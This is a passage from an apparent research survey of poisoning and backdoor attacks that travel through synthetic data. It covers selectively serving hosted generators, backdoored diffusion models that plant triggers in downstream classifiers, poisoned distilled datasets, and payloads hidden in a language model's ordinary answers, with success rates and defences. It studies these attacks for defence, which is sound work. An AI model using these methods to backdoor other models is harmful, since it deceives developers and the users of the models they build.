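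The best evidence that operators might serve customers selectively comes from their efforts to stop distillation. Companies that sell access to language models often forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes defences that alter a model's outputs so that models trained on them learn less, while keeping them useful to legitimate customers. In 2020, Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed a method, summarised in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), that returns wrong predictions for unusual queries and correct ones for the queries that ordinary users are expected to send.

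At least one company has built a defence of this kind into a product. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, by including a debugging file in a routine update (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). A developer who writes as alex000kim (2026) found a setting in the code that sends Anthropic's server a request to add definitions of fake tools to the model's instructions, in order to spoil the training data of anyone who records the traffic to train a competing model. The company can switch the setting on or off, and so vary what it serves.

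These defences are meant to protect the operator's product, and none of them is a backdoor. But they show that selective serving needs no new technology, and that an operator can have a commercial reason to harm a downstream model, particularly if the customer is breaking the terms of service.

It is less clear how easily an operator can identify such customers. *DistillGuard* (2026) points out that the service cannot tell a query sent for distillation from a legitimate one. This is true of a single query, but a long series can reveal what the customer is doing. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* describes PRADA, a 2019 system that monitors consecutive queries and raises an alarm when their pattern departs from normal use. It also cites an Anthropic report about distillation campaigns that spread their queries over many accounts, making such patterns harder to see. If a firm buys 50,000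 answers under its own name, the operator knows who the customer is.

The firm could send some of its questions from an unrelated account and compare the answers. But language models usually vary their wording from one run to the next, and a backdoor that affects a few dozen answers would be easy to miss. The strongest deterrent may be that the operator is identifiable and bound by a contract, and the firm can keep every answer as evidence.

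### Poison further upstream, and poison in the prompts

An outsider who poisons an honest generator's training data is the most distant attacker in the table. They might edit web pages that the generator's developer will collect, or contribute to the generator's fine-tuning data. NIST notes that developers gather some fine-tuning data and human feedback from large numbers of people. The attacker has to act before the developer finishes collecting data, possibly long before the eventual victim decides to build anything.

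The poison then has to pass through several stages that the attacker doesn't control. It must get past the developer's filters and survive assistant training, which Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoors did not. The victim must then ask questions that bring out the behaviour, and the victim's filters must let the answers through. Liang and colleagues argue that even a poisoning rate of 40% would not put more poison into the synthetic data, because the attacker has no influence over what the victim asks.

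The attacker benefits from the generator's reputation, because customers who would not download a model from an unknown account will readily train on text from a well-known company. But that company is honest and will presumably try to remove the backdoor if anyone finds it.

Neither this outsider nor the publisher can influence the prompts, but that influence is of little use by itself. If an attacker adds questions containing a trigger, a clean generator will answer them normally, and the resulting pairs will teach the downstream model to ignore the trigger. The attacker could write a prompt that instructs the generator to misbehave, but the instruction would be visible in the training pair unless the victim removed it.

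A few prompts from an attacker can make a large difference when the generator is also poisoned. In *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a developer collects some prompts from sources that an attacker can influence and has a poisoned teacher answer them. The attacker controls the teacher and some of the prompts, but doesn't write the responses. The paper compares this with conventional poisoning, in which the attacker writes entire prompt-response pairs. The comparison is useful because a backdoored student doesn't by itself show that the teacher was responsible. If the training data contain both the trigger and the behaviour, the student may be able to learn the backdoor from those examples alone.

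### Insiders at a data owner or provider

Owners of confidential records sometimes release synthetic records in their place. A hospital, for example, might train a generator on its patient files and give researchers artificial records with similar statistics. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, point out that research on this practice almost always treats the receiver as the attacker, who tries to recover private facts from the synthetic data. In their threat model, the attacker can instead be the owner of the real data, a provider the owner may hire to generate the synthetic version, or an intruder in either one's systems. The receiver uses or publishes the synthetic data.

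All of these attackers can access the real data. Before generation, they can substitute the wrong records or alter the right ones. During generation, they can use a generator that is too simple or stop its training early. After generation, they can distort the synthetic records before release. They can't control what the receiver uses the data for and don't know what checks the receiver will run, except that the receiver can't compare the synthetic data with the real data, because the synthetic data were made to keep the real data private.

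The attacker in this model wants to ruin the data, not to plant a backdoor. Liu and colleagues express the goal as

$$\max_{D'} \; d\big(p_{\tilde D},\, p_D\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{|D_a|}{|D|} \le r$$

where *D* is the real dataset, *D′* the attacker's altered version, *D̃* the synthetic data generated from it, and *D*ₐ the part the attacker tampered with. The attacker makes the statistical distance *d* between the synthetic and real data as large as possible while altering no more than a share *r* of the real data, which they set at 10%, 30% or 50%. An attacker who wants a backdoor would prefer a small distance, because the data should look and perform as expected. Giving the receiver access to the real records would therefore do more to expose sabotage than to expose a backdoor.

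Liu and colleagues tested the sabotage on three tables of 21,000 to 50,000 records with three kinds of generator. They trained classifiers on the synthetic records and measured their accuracy on real ones. Reversing 10% of the labels in the real data before generation lowered a small neural network's accuracy by 2.9%. Reversing 30% lowered it by 4.3%, and reversing 50% lowered it by 44%. These figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that even small manipulations can do substantial damage. Reversing a random half of the labels in a two-class dataset leaves no connection between the records and their labels, so the 50% result is the effect of destroying all the information in the labels.

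Liu and colleagues' measures of statistical distance predicted the damage poorly. One standard measure rose by 388% when they reversed 10% of the labels but by only 295% when they reversed half. They acknowledge that distance doesn't reliably predict loss of accuracy. The results for removing features are also inconsistent with the paper's explanation, which describes keeping only 10% of the features as the most severe version. That version reduced the neural network's accuracy by 8.9%, while keeping 50% reduced it by 23%.

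An attacker who tampers with records after they are generated can't predict whether the sabotage will work without knowing which method the receiver will use. Adding heavy random noise to the finished records cut the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear method, by 41%, but a random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than 1% on the same data.

These are availability attacks with no trigger, so the percentages are weak evidence about backdoors. The attackers' roles apply more readily. An insider who edits the finished records chooses the exact examples and is in effect a conventional poisoner. An insider who can change only the real records or the generator's settings has less control, because the generator will produce new records and may smooth out a small pattern. Insiders may also know more than Liu and colleagues assume, since a provider's staff could learn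 from a contract how the customer will use and check the data. But they have to deceive their colleagues as well as the customer.

### What the attacker gives up and gains

Vendors, republishers and insiders who edit finished data lose nothing by working from outside. Attackers who work through a generator mainly lose the ability to choose exact examples. They also usually can't see the victim's filters or training results, so they may never find out whether the attack worked.

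One poisoned generator can reach many victims. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed people who work with AI and found that 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties, while 24.3% used no third-party models. The survey asked about models that people adapt, not generators that write their training data, so it only roughly indicates how far an upstream attacker could reach. If 10,000 developers each trained a model on a poisoned generator's output and the backdoor carried over to one model in 200, the attack would produce 50 backdoored models.

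However, the attacker doesn't choose which 50. This is acceptable for someone who wants to promote a product or collect credentials from anyone, but reach is little help in getting into one particular bank. A popular generator also has more users who might notice something odd.

A generator can also supply poison repeatedly. An intruder who adds poisoned examples to a company's dataset has to break in again if the company finds and deletes them. But a company that cleans its model and keeps buying data from the same poisoned generator receives new poison with every batch. Further clean training slowly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but in this case it may never weaken the backdoor faster than the new poison strengthens it.

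The attacker also doesn't have to break into the victim's systems, so the attack leaves nothing unusual in the victim's access records. Even if the victim finds bad examples, it may be unable to tell whether the generator's developer planted them, an outsider poisoned the developer's data, or the generator made mistakes.

This trade-off is much weaker for the operator of a hosted generator, who can reach many customers and supply them repeatedly while giving up little control over the answers. The operator can also limit the attack to one customer. But the attack is easier to trace, since the victim knows who sent the data.

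### Which attackers can reach the firm?

The firm that buys answers to 50,000 customer questions is exposed to these attackers to very different degrees. If a rare trigger appears in 5 of the questions, a poisoned generator with a 90% attack success rate produces only 4 or 5 pairs containing both the trigger and the behaviour. That number applies to a publisher who had to choose the trigger in advance, and to an outsider who poisoned the generator's training data if the backdoor stays as strong through the developer's later training. It is far below the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for even a simple behaviour, though their experiment doesn't exactly match the firm's case.

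A hosted operator could do much better. Suppose 600 of the questions mention returning a product. The operator sees this, makes returns the trigger, and writes 600 answers that subtly discourage customers from asking for refunds. A publisher could have guessed that a shop's customers would ask about returns, and might get a similar number of poisoned answers into the data. But the publisher's generator would then show the behaviour to everyone who asked it about returns, while the operator could show it only to this firm.

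A publisher with a rare trigger could instead use the firm's own contact form. If an accomplice submits 300 questions containing the trigger and the firm adds them to its collection, the generator will answer about 270 of them with the target behaviour. The firm would then have roughly 275 harmful pairs rather than 4 or 5, without anyone entering its systems or writing answers by hand.

The vendor and the republisher matter only if the firm takes finished material. If it bought 50,000 ready-made pairs, the vendor could poison as many as it dared. If it downloaded a public set of questions and answers but kept only the questions, a dishonest republisher would have no more power than the person using the contact form, because the firm would have new answers written. An insider at the generator's company could do as much as the operator if their job let them change what the service sends to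 one customer. An insider who could only add examples to the model's training data would have almost as little power as the outsider, but would know more about how the developer filters those examples.

If the firm ran a downloaded generator on its own computers, the operator could not read the firm's questions and tailor the answers. The firm would still be exposed to the publisher and to anyone who had poisoned the publisher's data, but neither could change the generator after the download.

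## Can a compromised image source plant a backdoor in a classifier?

In experiments, compromised image sources have planted backdoors in classifiers. Several research groups have built poisoned image generators or altered synthetic datasets, trained classifiers on the pictures as a victim would, and found backdoors with attack success rates of up to 100%. The attack can also be easier than one on the firm that buys answers, because a poisoned generator can mark every picture of a class that the victim is certain to request.

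### Attacking the generator's own output is a different goal

Early research on backdoored image generators studied attacks on only the generator itself. In 2021 Rawat, Levacher and Sinn planted backdoors in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Their models produced normal pictures from ordinary random numbers and a picture of the attacker's choice from a secret input. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) describes a similar attack on diffusion models, the kind of generator used in most of the experiments below. A diffusion model starts with an image of random noise and removes the noise a little at a time until a picture remains. It learns to do this by predicting the noise that has been added to real pictures.

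These attacks succeed once the generator produces the attacker's chosen picture, but someone has to supply the trigger. In many attacks on diffusion models, the trigger is a pattern in the starting noise. Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) object in *TEMPO-Diffusion* that an attacker can't choose the noise when victims run the model on their own computers.

To plant a backdoor in a downstream classifier through a compromised image source, an attacker needs many images that carry the same mark, are produced without the attacker's help and look normal enough to train on. Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2026) propose four tests that such an attack must pass in *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*, and report that only their own attack passed all four.

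### From generator to classifier in three stages

In Data-Chain Backdoor, the attack by Lu and colleagues described earlier, the attacker first trains a diffusion model on a poisoned dataset:

$$D_p = \{(\tilde x_i,\, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}, \qquad \tilde x_i = \begin{cases} \tau_{t}(x_i) & \text{if } y_i = y' \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x*ᵢ is one of the *N* original pictures and *y*ᵢ is its label. The attacker picks a target class *y′* and a trigger pattern *t*, and the function *τ* adds that pattern faintly to a picture. If the target class is golf balls, every picture of a golf ball gets the pattern, and the other pictures and all the labels stay the same. The model then learns to treat the pattern as a feature of golf balls.

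In the second stage, the victim requests pictures by class name, and the pictures of golf balls contain the pattern and have the correct label, which makes this a clean-label attack. In the third stage, the victim's classifier learns to link the pattern with golf balls. The attacker can then add the pattern to a picture of anything else, and the classifier will tend to classify the picture as a golf ball.

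Lu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, the set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes that Turner and colleagues also used. They trained the generator from scratch, mixed its pictures with an equal number of real ones, and trained a classifier on the mixture. For comparison, they put the same triggers directly into real training photographs at the same poisoning rate. The table gives the attack success rates. The 5% columns are for a generator trained with the trigger on every picture of the target class, and the 2.5% columns are for one trained with the trigger on half of those pictures.

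| Trigger | Direct, 5% | Through generator, 5% | Direct, 2.5% | Through generator, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint stripes (SIG) | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| Turner and colleagues' method (LC) | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Pattern optimised on a stand-in classifier (Narcissus) | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| Pattern tailored to each picture (COMBAT) | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |
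| Lu and colleagues' variant with one pattern for all pictures (U-COMBAT) | 97.7% | 79.8% | 93.3% | 65.2% |

Simple triggers such as stripes passed through the generator almost intact, while finely detailed ones lost much of their effect. Marking only half of the target class weakened the attack much more when it went through a generator than when it did not. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the generator reproducing the pattern less consistently when it has been trained on golf balls both with and without it.

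The comparison slightly favours the generator because the mixed training set is larger than the purely real one. The same poisoning percentage therefore gives more poisoned pictures, about twice as many if Lu and colleagues used all the real photographs.

The victim could not have noticed the attack by checking accuracy on clean pictures, which was just over 94% for the backdoored classifiers and 93.8% for a classifier trained without any generated pictures. Developers with few real photographs, who have the most reason to use a generator, were also exposed. When Lu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on generated pictures, using features from an existing vision model, the attack success rate reached 60.3% with the stripes and 64.5% with U-COMBAT. In another test, with five real and 800 generated pictures per class, accuracy rose by more than 10% and the attack still worked.

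The attack was weaker on larger photographs. With ten classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, the stripes reached 66.8% and U-COMBAT reached 51.6%. Both reached about 75% when Lu and colleagues poisoned the real photographs directly.

### How many marked pictures does it take?

Lu and colleagues' generator marks every picture in the target class, which gives the attacker thousands of poisoned pictures, while Aiken and colleagues' generator marks only some of the pictures in one class. The trigger for the second generator is a small pattern in the starting noise, and ordinary random noise apparently sometimes resembles it enough to set off the backdoor. Aiken and colleagues chose a magenta square as the mark because a program could easily count it.

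Researchers trained classifiers entirely on generated pictures. In one test with 40 kinds of Canadian and US traffic signs, the victim requested 1,000 pictures of a certain sign, and the generator returned marked pictures of a different sign for about 27 of them (2.7%), yet the attack success rate was 100%.

Those 27 pictures had the wrong label. When the marked pictures showed the sign the victim had asked for, and so were correctly labelled, the attack success rate was 64.4%, even though the generator marked nearly 12% of them. The correctly labelled version reached 96.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 28.4% on a set of German signs. This matches Turner and colleagues' finding that a trigger adds little to a picture the classifier can already recognise.

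The results also depended on the victim's choice of sampler, the procedure a diffusion model uses to remove noise. Few victims would connect this choice with security. When Aiken and colleagues switched from the original sampler to a faster and more practical one, the rate fell from 100% to 53.8%, but in the corresponding test on German signs it rose from 80.3% to 98.5%. A publisher who doesn't know which sampler the victim will use therefore can't predict the result well.

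### Why faint triggers fade

Lu and colleagues needed 393 GPU-hours to train a large generator covering 200 classes from scratch, but only one GPU-hour to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a popular public generator, on ten classes. An attacker would therefore much rather fine-tune. But when Lu and colleagues simply fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures poisoned with the COMBAT trigger, the downstream attack success rate was 2.5%.

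One reason is that Stable Diffusion works on compressed images, whereas the small CIFAR-10 generator worked on pixels. An encoder turns each picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion model works on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. The grid keeps shapes and colours but loses fine detail, including faint pixel patterns.

Denoising removes more of the trigger with each step, because the model has learned to remove small irregular variations and produce smooth pictures. The model has also already learned what a golf ball looks like from an enormous number of pictures, and a short round of fine-tuning changes that only a little.

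Lu and colleagues designed a smoother trigger that is the same in every picture and survives blurring, trained the generator to keep marked and unmarked pictures distinct, and trained it to leave the other classes unchanged. Together, these three changes raised the attack success rate from 2.5% to 46.5%. Without the last change, the rate was 0.2%, because the pattern leaked into pictures of other objects and no longer predicted "golf ball". The leak also made the pictures visibly worse. A striped trigger, which is easier to reproduce, reached 63.7%.

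The test conditions behind the 46.5% somewhat favored the attacker. In the fine-tuning tests, Lu and colleagues used a stronger trigger on the test pictures than in the generator's training data. They call it slightly stronger, but for COMBAT it was 2.5 times as strong.

An attacker who controls the generation process can avoid the problem, because the image generator never has to learn the trigger. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who has a small set of real photographs, often 100 per class, and uses Stable Diffusion to make four variations of each. The attacker alters the compressed version of some pictures partway through denoising, so that about a fifth of the target class carries the trigger. The remaining denoising steps make the change hard to see but don't erase it.

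Xiang and colleagues also found that older clean-label attacks lose strength when the attacker adds the trigger to generated pictures instead of real ones. COMBAT's average attack success rate over six datasets fell from 22.7% to 7.9%. They trace this to a quantity that they call adversarial perturbation sensitivity:

$$M = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{class } c}\big[f_c(x + P(x))\big]$$

Here *x* is a picture from the target class *c*, *P(x)* is the trigger, and *f*_c is the probability that a clean classifier assigns to class *c*. *M* is the classifier's average confidence in the right answer after the attacker adds the trigger. If *M* is high, the pictures are still easy to recognise, so a new classifier can learn the class with little reliance on the trigger.

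On ten ImageNet classes, *M* was 0.33 for real pictures and 0.45 for generated ones, as the explanation predicts. On a set of pet photographs, *M* hardly differed (0.29 and 0.30), but COMBAT's success rate still fell from 18.1% to 4.4%, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

Xiang and colleagues' own attack averaged 71.7%, ranging from 39.9% on photographs of 196 car models to 98.3% on a subset of CIFAR-10. They also showed groups of five pictures to 20 people and asked which picture in each group contained a trigger. Although the participants had been told what triggers look like, they did no better than chance.

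This attacker needs far more access than the model publisher Lu and colleagues describe. The attacker must have the victim's original photographs, control how the new ones are made, and train a stand-in classifier, which in the main tests had the same design as the victim's. When the two designs differed, the attack success rate was between 50% and 98%. An online service to which developers upload photographs for augmentation would have most of this access.

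### Triggers in the victim's prompts

In *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*, Al Nahian and colleagues describe an attacker whose only action is to publish an altered copy of Stable Diffusion. The supplement explains that the attacker changes both the part that draws the picture and the text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers. If a request for a cat contains one of the attacker's chosen words, the model draws a different animal, such as a dog, with a small patterned patch. The victim asked for a cat and so mislabels the picture "cat", without the attacker having to alter the label.

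Al Nahian and colleagues simulated a victim who tries to catch this attack by using a second vision model to check whether each picture contains the object on its label. With a simple patch, only 0.5% of the marked pictures passed, and a classifier trained on the filtered data had an attack success rate of 3.4%. They then designed the patch to make vision models detect the target class and to survive Stable Diffusion's compression. With this patch, 97.2% of the marked pictures passed and the attack success rate was 99.8%. When the patch wasn't designed to survive compression, only 0.6% passed.

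The automated check therefore stops a careless attacker but not a skilled one. A person could still notice the dog, because the patch covers at most about a tenth of the picture.

The attack needs few marked pictures. With 10,000 generated pictures, it succeeded 50.3% of the time when the trigger words had a 0.5% chance of appearing in a prompt. That would be about 50 prompts if that chance applied to all of them. The success rate rose to 83.5% at a 1% chance and 94.2% at 2%.

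Real prompts probably would not contain the words that often. One of the paper's two strategies uses common misspellings of the target class's name, on the grounds that people make 2.45 to 3 spelling mistakes per 100 words. But that figure covers all spelling mistakes, and the attacker needs particular misspellings of one name. A developer who wants 10,000 pictures will also probably use a program to insert class names into a template, so a misspelling would appear in every prompt for that class or in none.

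The other strategy uses words that often appear in captions of the target class and rarely elsewhere. This is more plausible if the victim has a language model write varied descriptions. The attack success rate averaged 98.5% across seven classifier designs. Neither strategy works on a victim whose template contains none of the words. Lu and colleagues' attack doesn't have this weakness because it needs only the correctly spelled class name.

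These experiments support the idea that one poisoned generator can affect many victims. Al Nahian and colleagues tested twelve classifier designs, and the attacker did not need to know which one the victim would use. The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer generator, with a success rate of 91.3% for one pair of classes, though some of the pictures were grainy.

### Altering a distilled dataset

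An attacker can also alter synthetic pictures that someone else has already made. In Yang and colleagues' *Dark Distillation*, the attacker alters and republishes a distilled dataset, which is a condensed set of synthetic pictures. Dataset distillation, unlike teacher-student distillation, adjusts a few artificial pictures until a model trained on them performs as closely as possible to one trained on the full set. The 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 might become ten pictures, one per class, that look like abstract smears of colour.

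The attacker has only these smeared distilled pictures, but the trigger must later work on real photographs. Yang and colleagues solve this in three steps. First, the attacker trains a classifier on the distilled set. Next, the attacker starts from random noise and adjusts it until the classifier confidently recognises a given class, which produces rough substitutes for real photographs. Finally, the attacker adds the trigger to the substitutes and alters the distilled pictures so that a model trained on them puts triggered substitutes in the target class, while the rest of its training changes as little as possible. According to *Poisoned Distillation*, the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, this took 41.5 seconds for a ten-picture set.

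When the attacker and the victim used the same simple classifier design, the attack success rate was close to 100% in most tests. The loss of accuracy on clean pictures was minimal only for the smallest sets, although Yang and colleagues describe it as minimal in general. Accuracy fell from 27.8% to 25.8% with ten CIFAR-10 pictures, from 42.6% to 35.9% with 100, and from 54.2% to 35.3% with 500 made by another distillation method. The most useful distilled sets therefore lose the most accuracy, and a user who knows the accuracy the owner reported would notice the drop.

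The attack is also less reliable when the victim uses a different classifier design. With the ten-picture set and ResNet-18, a common design, the attack success rate averaged 51%, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points over ten runs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the rate with the same design was almost zero. When the attacker's classifier was changed, the averages ranged from 18% to 77%, again with wide variation. Yang and colleagues nevertheless call the attack highly effective across designs. *SNEAKDOOR* (2025) describes another attack on condensed datasets, in which the attacker fits the trigger to each picture to make it harder to notice.

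### What would a real victim's choices break?

The table compares what each attacker controls with three things a victim might do. "Real pictures" refers to the mixtures in the experiments, and the entries on labels and prompts are partly inferred from how the attacks work.

| Attack | Attacker controls | Checking labels | Real pictures | Choice of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | The generator | No help, because labels are correct | An equal number did not stop it | No help if the victim requests the target class |
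| Aiken and colleagues | The generator | Helps only against the versions with wrong labels | None used | No help, though the sampler matters |
| Al Nahian and colleagues | The generator, including its text encoder | Stops simple patches, and a person could spot the others | 4,000 alongside 10,000 generated ones did not stop it | A template without the trigger words stops it |
| Xiang and colleagues | The generation process, with access to the victim's photographs | No help, because labels are correct | One for every four generated ones did not stop it | No help |
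| Yang and colleagues | The finished distilled dataset | Little help, because the pictures are too abstract | None used | Not applicable |

Real pictures provide only limited protection. The classifier can learn from real photographs of golf balls to recognise one without the pattern. But no real picture of another object contains the pattern, so training never corrects the classifier for treating the pattern as a sign of a golf ball. Real pictures help more if they let the victim generate fewer images. If a developer has 5,000 photographs of golf balls and generates only 50 more, the attacker can poison at most 50 examples, which may be too few for a clean-label attack.

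A filter for picture quality would probably do little against Lu and colleagues' attack, since their poisoned generators produced pictures of nearly normal quality. They tested two defences on the finished classifier, and neither worked. One removes neurons that are rarely active on clean pictures, and the other looks for a suspiciously small pattern that moves every picture into one class. A victim might do better by examining the generated pictures as a group. If the same faint stripes run through thousands of golf ball pictures, averaging them would blur away the balls and leave the stripes. Averaging wouldn't reveal a pattern that differs from picture to picture.

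Cleaning the pictures with another diffusion model is a more general defence, but it had mixed results. When Xiang and colleagues cleaned the training pictures this way, the success rates of their attacks fell by 16 to 21 percentage points but stayed above 50%. Al Nahian and colleagues instead cleaned the pictures given to the finished classifier, which cut the attack success rate from 99.8% to 18.7% but also cut accuracy on clean pictures from 85.6% to 52.6%.

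A victim who has downloaded the generator can also search it for a trigger. Aiken and colleagues tried a method that reconstructs likely triggers from a diffusion model. At every setting, it found a working trigger in at least 13 of 15 attempts on the generators of German signs, but in no more than 6 of 15 on the CIFAR-10 generators. A customer of a hosted generator can't run such a search.

Of these attacks, Lu and colleagues' requires the least from the victim, who only has to download a generator and request an ordinary class of object. But in its realistic form, with a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, it succeeded only 46.5% to 63.7% of the time. Its trigger is a faint pattern spread across a digital picture. A system that classifies uploaded files would be exposed, since the attacker can edit a file before sending it. A car's camera would be much harder to attack this way, because the pattern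 would have to survive being photographed. A coloured square like the one in Aiken and colleagues' experiments would be easier to put on a real sign, but a victim would also be more likely to see it in the generated pictures.

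## Does a poisoned language model pass its backdoor on through the text it writes?

A poisoned language model rarely passes a backdoor on through its text if the trigger is rare and the victim chooses the prompts. Unlike a developer who requests pictures of golf balls, someone collecting questions for a language model usually has no reason to include the attacker's trigger.

Liang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on sets of 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned, then had it answer other questions from the same datasets, as a victim generating synthetic data might. Three of their attacks used poisoned data without a secret trigger to teach the model an opinion about a politician, a wrong value for a mathematical constant or a recommendation of one technology company. They also used five published methods to plant backdoors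 that made the model comply with harmful requests, respond negatively or refuse to help.

The poisoned models wrote almost no poisoned text. In the 15 backdoor tests, the infection rate was between 0% and 0.45%, although the attack success rate on triggered questions was above 84% in all but two. The data-poisoning attacks had infection rates between 0% and 1.10%. Liang and colleagues summarise these results as "below 0.1%", but several figures in their own tables are higher.

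In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether student models inherit a backdoor from a teacher's text. They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and these teachers refused 99.62% of triggered prompts on average. Students trained on 3,000 samples of the teachers' text refused only 1.72%, slightly less than the 2.19% they refused before distillation. Most settings had only one training run, but the result held for four student models and four triggers. Students trained on the teachers' output probabilities instead of their text inherited much more of the backdoor.

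Some other properties passed through text. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and had them answer unrelated general-knowledge questions. Students trained on those answers averaged 31.06% on GPQA, up from 26.25%. The smallest student gained nothing from a teacher that had not been trained on GPQA. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that training on a test changes a teacher's output broadly, while a backdoor changes it only when the trigger is present. A student that sees only untriggered answers has almost nothing to learn the backdoor from.

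### How many poisoned examples should a victim expect?

Liang and colleagues attribute their result to the questions people ask. They examined more than 4.3 million questions from three public datasets and estimated the share that concerned a poisoned topic, which was 0.09%, 0.23%, 0.24% and 0.00% in four comparisons. The attacker can choose how much poison goes into the generator's training data, but not how often the victim asks about the topic.

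The expected number of poisoned examples is therefore

$$E = N \times q \times s$$

where *N* is the number of prompts, *q* the share that touch the trigger, and *s* the chance that the generator then responds as the attacker wants. This leaves out answers that show the behaviour without the trigger, which do little to teach a backdoor.

The 0.09% share came from a dataset of 939,343 questions, so about 845 of them touched on the topic. The table applies the formula to that dataset and to the firm that buys 50,000 answers. The 90% response rate and the frequency of the rare trigger are assumptions.

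| Prompts | Share that touch the trigger | Chance of the target behaviour | Expected poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 939,343 | 0.09% (a topic) | 100% | 845 |
| 939,343 | 0.09% (a topic) | 90% | 761 |
| 50,000 | 0.09% (a topic) | 90% | 41 |
| 939,343 | 1 in 10 million (a rare string) | 90% | 0.08 |

If the trigger is a rare string, even a developer with almost a million prompts should expect no poisoned examples. An attacker can improve the odds by building the trigger from words that the victim's data probably contain, as in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*.

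Poisoning the generator more heavily can raise *s*, but never above 100%. Once the generator almost always responds to the trigger, more poison can add examples only by making the behaviour appear without the trigger. That would raise the infection rate but, as Pallakonda and colleagues found, also expose the backdoor during ordinary requests.

Poison can enter synthetic data through the source text even if the generator is clean. When Nvidia had a Qwen model rewrite web pages, for example, each prompt contained a page that a stranger had written. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that rewriting removed unnatural strings, such as those used in attacks that make a model produce gibberish, but that about two-thirds of the claims intended to change a model's beliefs survived. Rewriting therefore seems to defend better against rare triggers than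 against ordinary-looking propaganda.

### Is a tiny share safe?

Liang and colleagues treat these shares as negligible, which would be reasonable if an attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned data. But Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 poisoned documents, however much clean text surrounded them, so 761 examples could be enough. Neither study tested this inference, and it applies only to triggers common enough to appear in hundreds of prompts.

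There are good reasons to doubt that the threshold applies to text written by a poisoned model. Some of the model's answers will express the attacker's opinion only weakly, whereas Souly and colleagues wrote every poisoned document themselves. Pallakonda and colleagues also needed at least three times as many examples for a more complicated behaviour.

Liang and colleagues' experiments were too small to answer the question. At a share of 0.09%, their larger training set of 5,000 questions would contain only four or five poisoned examples. A downstream model could appear safe because it was trained on so few, which wouldn't show that the same share is harmless in a dataset of a million.

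*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about dilution. The researchers trained models on requests to name a bird. In 600 poisoned examples, the request contained a certain first name and the answer was an American bird name that had fallen out of use since the 19th century. In the clean examples, the request contained a different first name and the answer was a bird name still in use. The researchers then asked the models general questions and counted how often they answered like someone from the 19th century.

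When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 600 poisoned examples alone, it did this in 8.1% of its answers to questions containing the trigger name. When they added 20,000 clean examples, the rate rose to 71.9%, although the poisoned examples now made up less than 3% of the data. The behaviour remained rare with other names.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples strengthen the backdoor by providing a contrast. When every request for a bird contains the trigger name, either the name or the task could explain the old-fashioned answers. Their simplified mathematical model predicts that the language model will mostly link those answers to the task. Requests without the name, paired with modern answers, show that the old-fashioned answers depend on the name. A victim's ordinary data could strengthen a backdoor in the same way, particularly if the clean and poisoned examples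 have a similar format. Unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect by itself.

But the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. When Clarke and colleagues trained another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, with only 100 poisoned examples in a training set of the same total size, it showed the behaviour in 7.7% of its answers, compared with 77.3% for 600. These results suggest that a victim should count the examples likely to contain both trigger and behaviour as well as calculate their share, though they don't establish a universal threshold.

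The firm's expected 41 examples would be fewer than any of the successful language-model attacks above required. A large developer that asks the same mix of questions would collect many more. A bigger synthetic dataset may therefore be riskier for a topic trigger, even at the same infection rate.

### Hiding the payload in ordinary answers

Liang and colleagues then looked for an attack that does not depend on the victim asking about a particular topic. In their Virus Infection Attack, the attacker still poisons the generator's training data but puts the payload (the text to be spread) inside answers to unrelated questions. An answer about a holiday itinerary, for example, might contain a sentence about a politician. The generator learns to insert such sentences into its own answers, so almost any ordinary prompt from the victim can produce them.

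The attacker chooses where in an answer to place the payload and can disguise it. In the most heavily disguised version, the attacker picks answers on related subjects and has a language model write text that connects the payload to its surroundings. The table gives infection rates for the three data-poisoning attacks, all with 2% of the generator's training data poisoned. The first column of results gives the higher of the rates from two ordinary methods.

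| Payload | Ordinary poisoning | Virus Infection Attack | With disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion about a politician | 0.20% | 72.44% | 22.98% |
| Wrong mathematical fact | 1.10% | 28.68% | 14.48% |
| Recommendation of one company | 0.06% | 66.14% | 58.00% |

The victim's data can therefore contain a much larger share of poison than the generator's training data did. Placing the payload at random points worked about as well as the more elaborate search used in the middle column, and better for the mathematical fact. Most of the effect seems to come from putting the payload inside ordinary answers, not from choosing the exact position.

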